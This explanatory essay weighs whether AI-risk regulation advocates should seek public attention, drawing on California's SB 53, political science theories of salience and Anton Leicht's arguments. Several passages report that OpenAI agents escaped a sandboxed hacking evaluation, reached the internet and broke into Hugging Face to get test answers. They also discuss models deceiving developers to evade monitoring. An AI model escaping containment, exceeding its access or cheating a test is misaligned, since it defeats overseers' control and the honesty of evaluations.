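# Should advocates for AI risk regulation seek public attention or avoid it?

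## The question, the rules at stake and how attention is measured

Advocates of AI risk regulation want governments to put binding safety duties on the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They disagree about whether to seek public attention. Some want to make AI risk a public cause, with protests, press coverage and appeals to voters, so that politicians suffer politically for doing nothing. Others want officials, experts and companies to settle the rules among themselves, because they fear that a public fight would divide the political parties or produce badly drafted laws. Frontier AI laws are few and recent, so much of the evidence on this choice comes from other fields.

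One possible rule would require a company that builds frontier AI to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong with a model. If advocates first pursue this rule in a closed negotiation, they bring a draft to a legislator's office, where staff, agency officials and company lawyers go through it clause by clause over some months. They decide whether the theft of a model must be reported even if nobody gets hurt, how many days the company has to report, which agency receives the report and whether the public may read it. Few voters know that the bill exists. The advocates can get a precise text this way, but the companies know far more than the other participants about their own systems. If the companies insist on a narrow definition of what must be reported, the advocates have little to threaten them with.

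Suppose the advocates run a public campaign instead. They publicize an accident, fill the hearing room and get constituents to phone. Legislators who had ignored the bill want their names on it, and a company that opposes it has to do so publicly. But the message that reaches voters is "make them report", which doesn't specify what counts as an incident. Opponents can campaign too. One party may adopt the bill and the other turn against it, and a governor who would have signed an obscure bill may veto a famous one. Both scenarios are simplified, and people who study lawmaking dispute nearly every step in them.

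### What the rules require

California has a reporting duty of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect their models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house.

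There is no natural threshold for calling a model "frontier", and small changes in the definition move many models in or out. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives estimates for May 2026 of three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more between the two. All nine schemes have developers write and publish a safety framework and assess and reduce risks, but they differ on other duties. One California bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but none of the newer state bills do. In July 2025, SB 53 was amended to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text dropped that requirement.

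These are technical safety rules: legal duties whose value depends on precise drafting. SB 53's reporting duty shows how much can hang on a few words. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
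- a catastrophic risk comes true, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarized the bill in July 2025, it listed unauthorized access to the weights as a reporting trigger without mentioning injury. Under the signed text, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until someone was harmed.

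An incident at OpenAI tested the wording in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with its usual safeguards off. The AI agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the four categories and concluded that OpenAI arguably owed no report. Nobody had died or been hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The agents may have deceived their developer, and the test was meant to bring out hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But with no injuries and little financial loss, it was hard to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is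 firmer about the exception, saying that it covers this kind of test. California's emergency office, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the wording now applies in three states.

The emergency office says the legislature never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. There is also a case for starting modestly. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that early rules may lock in bad policy while late ones may leave people exposed, and they present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. But if the aim is to gather evidence, Arnold and Llerena's objection is hard to answer. A company often cannot know whether an incident involved deception,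 or raised the risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

A law's wording also determines who can read a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and the emergency office's summaries don't begin until 2027, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The public learned of the July break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. A reporting law can therefore work as written without drawing any public attention.

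### Who the advocates are

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to a floor analysis for the California Legislature (2025). They are among the policy groups that draft bills, brief staff and testify. The field also includes research organizations that test models or study the law, and safety researchers inside the AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, focuses its briefings on federal policy.

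The protest groups are newer and smaller. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced development and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a field that has historically worked behind the scenes and is now debating whether to continue. The line between the camps is blurry. A policy group that negotiates clauses may also be quoted in the press, and some protesters want much more than a reporting duty.

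### What salience means

Salience is how much the public notices an issue and weighs it in judging politicians. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper defines it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", in a line that *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on his work, quotes. A standard model of voting makes the idea exact. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, writes voter *i*'s regard for a politician as

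$$U_i = a_0 + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x + u_i$$

Here *S* is the voter's position on issue *j* and *Q* is the politician's. The exponent *x* sets how steeply the effect of disagreement grows with distance. *B* is negative, so distance lowers the voter's regard for the politician, and *u* covers everything else. The salience weights *b* add up to 1 for each voter, so if a voter gives AI more weight, some other issue must get less.

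Opinion is the *S* in this model. Someone can hold a firm view on AI testing and give it almost no weight when voting. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, in the political science publication Good Authority (2024), point to gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States. Polls show majorities for both, but smaller groups of voters who care intensely about them have kept them from becoming law. A poll in which most people favor AI regulation is therefore evidence about opinion, but weak evidence about salience.

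Polarization is the sorting of opinion along party lines. It can occur on issues that few voters think about and be absent from issues that voters of both parties care about a great deal. An issue is politicized when it moves out of expert or administrative hands and into open political conflict. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, take three conditions for politicization from earlier scholars: people hold differing positions, the media cover the issue intensively, and the public sees it as relevant. The differing positions need not follow party lines. The 2024 fight over SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, was politicized but not very polarized, since it set a Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, against a Democratic state senator, Scott Wiener.

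### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure public attention with a survey question that George Gallup devised in the 1930s: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" The answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave each of about 900 American adults one of four versions of the question in September 2009 and recorded the first problem each person named.

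| Problem asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important, country, today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important, world, today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important, world, in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious, world, in the future, "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey that November showed much the same contrast between the first and last versions. Many people also see catastrophic AI risk as a future and global danger, so the traditional question probably understates concern about it. But the last version isn't necessarily the better measure of salience, because a legislator who faces an election next year may reasonably care more about what troubles voters today.

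Wlezien argues that whether people see an issue as a problem depends on both the weight they give it and the gap between what they want and what they have. Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2, and the gaps are 2 and 4. Multiplying weight by gap gives 1.0 for the economy and 0.8 for AI, so she names the economy as the most important problem. If the economy then recovers and its gap shrinks to 1, its product falls to 0.5, and she names AI. A pollster would record a jump in the salience of AI, though her weights haven't changed. Asking for the most important "issue" instead hardly helps, because Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar.

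People may also answer with whatever is in the news. Johns's *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections* found that in 2005 respondents often named issues that were prominent in the campaign but had no particular influence on their own votes. The figures also depend on how pollsters group the answers. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1 to 7.5 percent of respondents used even the most common term, "inflation", so a low figure for AI means little without the figure for the top answer.

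Another approach is to ask people how much an issue matters to them or to their vote. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined such questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980 and found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they had rated important. People seem to be bad at reporting their own reasons. They can also call every issue very important without having to choose among them, as Kustov and Dennison note.

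Researchers can measure attention without a survey by counting media stories. Epstein and Segal, in *Measuring Issue Salience*, proposed press coverage as a measure for elites whom researchers cannot survey, such as Supreme Court justices. Coverage may also matter to politicians directly. In an account in Good Authority, Culpepper argues that they use it to infer what voters care about. But coverage shows what editors chose to print, and a raw count of AI stories combines different subjects. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones concentrated on its social, economic and environmental harms.

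After a large AI accident, the number of articles about AI could triple while the share of people naming AI as the top problem barely changes and votes do not change at all. Whether AI has become "salient" depends on which of these measures one uses. For a strategy meant to frighten legislators, the effect on votes matters most and is the hardest to observe.

### Four ways to succeed or fail

The simplest test of a strategy is whether a binding rule became law. SB 53 became law, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

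The order reverses when the bills are compared on content, meaning what a rule requires once it exists. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and SB 53 requires neither. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He may be right, but the bill was vetoed and never took effect.

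Durability is whether a rule lasts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up reporting on advanced AI without a vote in Congress, and the Trump administration rescinded it. A law can also keep its name while its terms change. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, and by March 2026 the amended act largely matched California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

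Blocking means defeating a measure that the advocates oppose. In 2025, for example, Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Its defeat created no new safety duties, but it left states free to create them.

A strategy can do well on one of these and badly on another because each depends on different people. Passing a rule requires a majority and a signature, and an advocate can often get both by conceding some of the rule's content. Getting good content requires someone who can argue over each clause, which a crowd cannot do. A rule lasts if somebody still cares enough to defend it when the government changes, and a little-known rule may have few defenders, or few enemies. Blocking a measure requires only enough people to say no, which is a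 simple enough message for a public campaign.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to credit any of this to a strategy. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026, with the incident in the headlines, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attention probably helped, but it came from an accident that also gave everyone new information about the risk. A campaign that drew as much attention without an accident might not have changed the company's position at all.

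## Theories of what public attention does to regulation

Political scientists debated the effects of public attention long before the first frontier AI bills. Some of their theories explain who wins disputes over the text of a rule, while others explain whether a legislature passes anything at all. Because these are different outcomes, theories that seem to conflict can both be right.

### Business power when few people are watching

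Culpepper's thesis is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, 2021). He calls rulemaking "quiet politics" when most voters ignore the issue and "noisy politics" when parties, the media and voters take part. His book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), is about the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, where managers of large firms usually got the rules they wanted.

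If voters don't care how a law defines an AI incident, a legislator gains little by learning the subject or by overruling the people who already know it, many of whom work for AI companies. Legislators and reporters therefore defer to these experts. Companies can also pay lobbyists to follow a bill through every draft. Governments often give technical questions to informal working groups, where managers help set the terms of the debate before elected politicians get involved. Culpepper thinks managers owe their influence to this deference and lobbying capacity, not to campaign donations. If he is right, a cap on donations would do little to help an advocate who is losing an argument about definitions.

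Once many voters care about an issue, politicians can win votes with it, so parties take it up. *Quiet politics* adds that business journalists then find it worthwhile to learn the technical details, which makes the companies' expertise less exclusive. Companies lose the advantage they had when few voters cared, and they have to look for allies and persuade the public as other groups do, though they may still win.

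Culpepper's second dimension is how formal the institutions are. Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network*, adapt his two-by-two table to Denmark, replacing "informal" and "formal" with "extra-parliamentary" and "parliamentary". With Culpepper's labels restored, it looks like this:

| | Informal institutions | Formal institutions |
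|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Social partner bargaining: unions and employers negotiate while the public watches | Partisan contestation: parties fight over the rule in parliament |
| **Low salience** | Private interest governance: organized interests write and apply the rules themselves | Bureaucratic network negotiation: interest groups settle the rule with officials |

Business has the most influence in the bottom left cell, because it makes the rules directly, without going through a state regulator. An AI company's own safety framework, if no law requires it, belongs in that cell. Clause-by-clause talks over an obscure state bill are closer to the bottom right, where companies still have the advantage in expertise but a legislator can overrule them. The fight over SB 1047 was nearer the top right. So "quiet" covers two different situations, and an advocate who worries about industry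 capture has more reason to avoid voluntary standards than a little-known bill.

One defense of quiet rulemaking is that good policy is often tedious to make, as a blog post in The Political Quarterly argues. Officials have to consult the people a rule affects, partly because those people know where it will go wrong, and the public won't stay interested for the whole process. The post concedes that the people who do stay interested will include those with the most at stake. For advocates, a lot then depends on whether they can afford to stay involved too.

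### Populism, unions and the fights business wins in public

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) revises his theory for an age of populism. Business had relied on expertise and elite connections to justify settling issues in private, and populist politicians attack both experts and elites. Populism also divides business, for example by setting exporters against firms that sell only at home. But private deals have survived even under populist governments. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while keeping its bargains with German carmakers.

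The Hungarian case matters for AI because the public can pay attention to one issue while overlooking a closely related one. A legislature could debate chatbots and children in public for months while a handful of people settled the definition of a reportable incident. Advocates who draw public attention to AI in general may therefore do nothing for the specific clause they care about.

Culpepper also doubts that attention works as well as it used to. Voters can discipline politicians only if they hear about the same events, and partisan outlets now often cover different stories. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets cover different AI harms, which is consistent with his concern. A campaign might reach both audiences and still leave them wanting different laws.

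Unions can also gain from private bargaining. Ibsen and colleagues drew on 80 interviews and a map of the boards and committees on which powerful Danes sit together. They found that leaders of the Danish metalworkers' union worked closely with the association of exporting manufacturers and got much of what they wanted through quiet deals. But other unions, especially in the public sector, had different interests, and a union leader who campaigned aggressively on one issue risked losing access. Union leaders had that access because they represented workers whom the exporters needed. Most AI policy groups have no comparable leverage. They can offer expertise and some political cover, which may be enough to gain access but probably won't persuade a company that is determined to refuse.

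Business can win even when an issue gets public attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks fought European rules on how much capital they must hold by deliberately making this technical issue more salient. The banks persuaded other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened them. Swiss business groups helped defeat an inheritance tax in a referendum by warning that investment would leave, but they failed to stop a 2013 initiative against "fat-cat" salaries, which 67.9 percent of voters supported.

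*From Quiet to Noisy Politics* (Mach, David and colleagues, 2021) suggests that business unity helps to explain such differences, and adds it to Culpepper's two dimensions. Businesses can do well in public if they are united, and have trouble even in private if they are divided. Culpepper points out that governments can exploit these divisions. When large British banks saw that strict reforms were coming after the financial crisis, each began to fight for its own exemptions. AI developers differ in size, business model and how much safety testing they already do, so advocates may gain as much by splitting them as by stirring up voters.

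### Bringing more people into the fight

E. E. Schattschneider made a more general case for going public in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He argued that the number of people in a conflict can decide who wins it. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. People who are doing well in a private conflict have reason to keep others out, because they already know the balance of forces. The losers appeal to public authority and bring in outsiders. Schattschneider called the first tendency the privatization of conflict and the second its socialization.

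Suppose an advocate is losing an argument with company lawyers over whether the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident. She could tell the legislature's national security committee, whose members may worry about foreign spies. But small developers might also hear about the bill and object to the paperwork. By Schattschneider's argument, involving more people will change the balance between the two sides, but she can't use it to predict which side will gain. She has little to lose by involving them if she is certain to be defeated in private, but if she already has a tolerable draft, she could lose it.

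Opponents of a policy can also widen the conflict. Schattschneider's example was public housing, whose opponents pushed for local referendums on individual projects so that voters would notice them.

He also thought the greatest danger to any cause came from bigger, unrelated conflicts that compete for people's attention and loyalty. When a dispute about incident reports reaches the whole electorate, it may become a dispute about the president or big government, and voters will take sides on those grounds. This is a serious problem for advocates who want a precise rule, because the people they bring in may care more about a different issue.

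### Bursts of attention, and what remains afterwards

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe American policy as long periods of stability broken by short periods of rapid change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In the stable periods, a small set of officials, legislators and interest groups handles an issue with little public attention. Negative feedback keeps the policy stable, because when one group gains too much, its rivals mobilize and push back.

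During a burst of public attention, the feedback is positive. Political leaders sense that the public is worried and start talking about the issue, which worries the public more and draws in more leaders. Change in one place also makes change elsewhere more likely. Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories against the tobacco industry, others copied them, and the industry eventually settled for hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments also create and redesign institutions in these periods, and those institutions manage the issue after the public stops paying attention.

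If this theory is right, advocates can expect small amendments in quiet times and large changes only in bursts. Bursts are short, so advocates who avoid publicity would need to have a draft ready beforehand. But Baumgartner and Jones call the changes unpredictable, so advocates can't use their theory to decide when to prepare or to judge whether a campaign could start a burst by itself. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* adds that policy may jump to a lower level of output as well as a higher one. A burst of attention to AI could therefore end in federal preemption with no new duties.

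Anthony Downs was interested in why attention fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists but the public pays it little attention.
2. The public discovers the problem with alarm, and with great enthusiasm for solving it.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by large groups.
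4. Interest gradually declines. As Simonpoli (2023) summarizes it, some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the prospect of change and others get bored, often just as a newer issue arrives.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue stays in limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

Peters and Hogwood (1985) noticed in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs left unclear whether a law passes before or after the third stage, when the costs become obvious. The order matters a great deal. If the law is already in force by then, public enthusiasm has produced an agency, which will outlast that enthusiasm because it has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. If the costs become obvious first, people may lose interest before an agency exists.

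Peters and Hogwood looked for the issue-attention cycle in 2,071 cases where the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity fell after the peak but was still on average 66 percent higher than before it. This suggests that a burst of attention has a lasting effect on government activity. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the federal government took on more tasks over these decades anyway, and a reorganization can leave policy unchanged.

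Public attention also doesn't always fade as expected. Morgan and Ibsen cite a March 2014 British poll in which only 13 percent of adults put Europe among their top three election concerns. Within a few years, membership of the European Union dominated British politics, and business leaders and ministers could not return it to quiet negotiation, even by arguing that the details were too technical for public bargaining. Advocates who start quietly can usually go public later, but they may not be able to return to working quietly afterward.

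### Issues that are both famous and complicated

Incident reporting is complex, so it would be a difficult subject for a mass campaign even if everyone had heard of it. William Gormley, a political scientist who studied regulation, sorted issues by how complex they are and how much the public notices them. Complex issues produce "board room politics" when few people notice them and "operating room politics" when the public does. Simple issues produce "street-level politics" when few people notice them and "hearing room politics" when the public does.

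A successful public campaign would move frontier AI from the "board room" category to the "operating room" category. Politicians would then have a reason to act, but they would still need experts to tell them what to do, many of whom would still work for the companies. Culpepper expects journalists and politicians to learn the details once voters care. That is plausible for executive pay, a number anyone can understand, but less so for the question of when a model's deception "materially" raises the risk of catastrophe.

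Gormley's earlier work on electricity and other utilities, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983), is closer to the advocates' problem. Gormley distinguished citizen groups ("grass-roots advocates") from state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel ("proxy advocates"), and hypothesized that citizen groups would be effective when an issue was not very technical. If so, a protest group could be effective in demanding "don't ban state AI laws" but not in arguing over how a law should define a technical term. Advocates who want both attention and good drafting might ask for a public office with its own technical staff, which could argue with the companies after public attention fades.

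### Why attention might stop a law from passing

Under most of these theories, politicians can respond to an aroused public by making rules. In the US Congress, they may block each other instead. Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued in 2021 in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, that Congress passes bipartisan laws because few people are watching. They called this the Secret Congress hypothesis.

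Public attention could lead a senator to vote against a bill she likes, even if its text and her opinion of it stay the same. Suppose she belongs to the party that doesn't hold the White House, and the bill is about AI incident reporting. If the bill is obscure, she can vote for it and perhaps get some credit from the few people who follow the subject. If it is famous, its passage will look like a success for the president. Votes for Congress now closely track approval of the president, so her party may lose seats as a result. Her own primary voters may also prefer a senator who fights the other side to one who gets things done. She therefore votes against the bill if it is famous.

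The argument draws on earlier research about parties. John Aldrich and David Rohde wrote that as conflict between the parties increases, a legislative victory by one does more harm to members of the other. Frances Lee argued that presidents tend to deepen partisan disagreement on the issues they champion. The president is a highly visible party leader, so members of both parties have a stake in whether the president's proposals succeed, whatever they think of them. Something similar may happen inside Congress without the president. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006) describes how procedures and struggles over control of Congress turn a many-sided issue into a highly partisan one.

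Lee's claim is narrower than the hypothesis Yglesias and Bazelon partly based on it. She was writing about the president's involvement, but an issue can become famous without it. An AI accident, for example, might alarm both parties. If the issue weren't associated with either party, a senator could vote for a famous bill without giving either one a victory. Yglesias and Bazelon partly accept this, since much of their advice is about avoiding a partisan label. They tell advocates to present a bill as common sense, find supporters in both parties and educate congressional staff, and they advise against hashtag campaigns and mass-membership groups that "demand" change. They also suspect that many groups seek publicity because funders like visible activity.

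They don't claim that attention always prevents legislation. A party with enough votes can pass a famous bill alone, and many of the best-known American laws passed that way. Their advice is for people who lack those votes, and it assumes that the two parties are closely matched and that the president's success hurts the other party. In California, Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so Republicans can't deny them a win by blocking a bill. The Secret Congress theory therefore can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

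Another difficulty is that a lack of controversy may explain both why some bills pass easily and why reporters ignore them.

### Where the theories conflict

Culpepper's theory and Secret Congress could both be true, since the first is mainly about what laws contain and the second is mainly about whether they pass. Quiet bills would then pass more often but suit industry better. Suppose an advocate values a strong reporting law at 10 and a weak one at 4. She thinks a quiet bill has a 50 percent chance of passing in the weak form, and a publicized bill has a 15 percent chance of passing in the strong form. The quiet bill is worth 2 on average and the publicized one 1.5, so she should stay quiet. If she raises her estimate for the publicized bill to 25 percent, it is worth 2.5 and she should go public, even if she still accepts both theories.

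The calculation leaves out what happens if no bill passes. Gridlock helps companies when they are content with current law, but it helps the advocates when companies want something from Congress, such as preemption of state laws. A burst of attention that blocks a safety bill could therefore also block preemption and leave the state laws in place.

The theories contradict each other about a bill that is well known, popular with voters of both parties and opposed by industry. Culpepper would expect politicians to move toward the voters' position. Yglesias and Bazelon would expect the party out of power to oppose the bill because passing something popular would help the president. Frontier AI regulation could become this kind of issue.

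Advocates can also negotiate quietly while threatening a noisy public fight. Mach and colleagues recount that for much of the twentieth century, the Swiss left forced referendums on matters such as wealth taxes and banking secrecy, and lost them. But the government regularly answered with counterproposals that gave the left part of what it wanted. Referendums created outside pressure because industry liked them less than a compromise. The negotiation could stay private as long as everyone involved knew that the other side could leave it.

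### What the theories predict

The later evidence can test six predictions:

1. **Content (Culpepper):** As a bill goes through drafting, clauses that companies oppose should disappear more often when few people are watching. Bills that got stricter in obscurity, with no outside pressure, would count against him.
2. **Passage (Secret Congress):** Attention should do the most harm where the parties are evenly matched and the president has taken a side. If it does as much harm in one-party states, the cause is probably something else, such as industry lobbying.
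3. **Blocking (Gormley and Secret Congress):** Public campaigns should be better at stopping measures than at passing them.
4. **Durability (Downs, and Peters and Hogwood):** Rules that create an office, a budget or a group of beneficiaries should survive the loss of public interest. Rules without them should weaken or lapse.
5. **Direction (Schattschneider):** Widening a conflict should help the side that was losing, unless a larger partisan conflict absorbs the issue. If so, opinion on AI should start to follow party lines as attention grows.
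6. **Threats:** Quiet negotiations should produce stronger rules when advocates have a credible alternative, such as a ballot measure. If the rules are just as strong without one, expertise and goodwill matter more than Culpepper's theory allows.

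## What AI advocates say for and against seeking attention

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes a newsletter on AI politics, has argued in detail for keeping frontier AI rules out of public attention. He favors regulation but expects advocates to get a worse version if they publicize it. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (2026) borrows the idea of Secret Congress and adds reasons why AI in particular is a bad subject for mass politics. His critics include organizers, protesters and people who worry about human extinction. Many of them think the danger is greater than he does, and that advocates have already tried private negotiation and failed.

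### Attention that follows the economy

Leicht starts by arguing that public feeling about AI will mostly depend on other things, because the effects of AI are diffuse and hard to trace. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI, but if the economy grows, few will give AI the credit. Politicians who notice the issue will ask how it fits their existing message. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, came to support a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, turned on the AI labs. How far either gets will depend on how voters feel about the economy and the country, which AI policy groups can't control.

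ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the 2026 midterm elections, says that firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. It suggests that a few local job losses could be enough to start a national fight, because so many politicians would gain from talking about them. *AI populism's warning shots* similarly predicts that most people who regulate or protest AI from now on will care mainly about agendas they already had. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes local fights over data centers as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

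But people can also worry about AI because of something AI did. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a congresswoman's meeting with constituents in suburban New Jersey in September. His neighbors, who had been reading about the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, asked her about data centers and about self-improving machines taking over the world. This was only one meeting, and Barrett himself regards AI executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Still, the neighbors were reacting to a real incident of the kind that safety advocates want companies to report. Leicht's premise is probably right about most of the attention AI gets, but not all of it.

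### Rules with a harmful second-best version

In many areas of policy, a law that is roughly right is better than none, but Leicht thinks this is often not true of frontier safety. For example, a heavy-handed law might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He concludes that attention does the most damage to rules that need to be precise.

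Leicht's main example is a pause in AI development, which he discusses in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). If only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would move to other countries, so most pause advocates want an international treaty. To pass anything, though, they need allies who care about jobs, wealth or the environment, and these allies have larger lobbies. When the coalition has to compromise, it will give up the provisions that only safety advocates care about. Congress could also pass a domestic moratorium before the next presidential primaries, while a treaty would take much longer. Legislators would therefore pass the moratorium and promise to deal with the treaty later.

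*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, predicts that national security officials would strongly oppose a pause that bound only the United States, leading the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. In the comments, Leicht answers that this requires an unlikely balance of power, with a movement strong enough to defeat every other opponent of a pause, yet too weak to stop security officials from delaying the pause during long negotiations. The reply objects similarly to his own scenario, in which safety advocates have enough influence to popularize a pause but not enough to shape it. Neither side has much evidence about how likely either balance is.

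The example of a pause also favors Leicht's case because a bad pause could do real harm. A badly drafted incident-reporting duty would probably lead to useless or missing reports, which would waste money and perhaps delay a better law, but it wouldn't send AI development abroad, as a bad pause could. The argument about precision is therefore much stronger against a public campaign for a pause than against one for reporting.

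### Fixed demands and capture by other causes

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that people join movements because of a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge success by the demand. If the leaders change it, members may feel betrayed and split into factions. But useful AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. Leicht says that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. The first example is convincing, but the second is less so because the EU's AI Act still uses that threshold.

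He thinks road safety campaigners had an easier time because anyone could see whether fewer people were dying, which let them move from seat belts to speed limits. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so leaders can't use it to justify a new demand. The rules that policy groups currently want, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are also too modest to draw a crowd.

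People with other aims could take over a movement that seeks public attention. Many recruits would join because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs, and demands on those subjects are easier to explain than demands about catastrophic risk. A politician could then win the movement's votes with a law that did nothing about that risk.

Alex McCoy works on left-wing coalitions for Humans First, a political advocacy group. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, that the groups that organize will shape what it does, and that if safety advocates stay away, the law will leave out their concerns. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* likewise holds that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway and that safety advocates should try to steer it.

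Leicht agrees that the movement is coming, but he thinks safety advocates can do little to steer it and will damage their own position by joining it. He and McCoy disagree about how much influence a small group gains by joining a large one, which nobody has measured for AI. McCoy's argument is plausible for a broad provision, such as a ban on some use of AI, because allies can understand it and fight for it. It is less plausible for a technical definition, unless the movement's leaders trusted the experts enough to adopt their text.

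### Real support that looks manufactured

Leicht also worries about astroturfing, the practice of making an organized campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks the moratorium lost partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing populist conservatives, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls against it by tracing them to the groups' donors.

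Some movement builders answer that a vote counts no matter who prompted it. Leicht replies that a politician who hears from 5,000 activists treats them as a sign of wider public opinion, not as 5,000 votes to win, and that they are a weaker sign if somebody recruited them. He adds that officials in the Trump administration already watch who funds AI safety groups.

Politicians can check the wider public mood in national polls, whose results advocacy groups can't manufacture by arranging phone calls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the wording, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

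These polls don't measure how much people care about the issue, though. In his early 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht wrote that safety regulation polls well but is absent when people rank their priorities. This is awkward for his later advice, because organizing is one of the few ways to show politicians that some voters care a lot.

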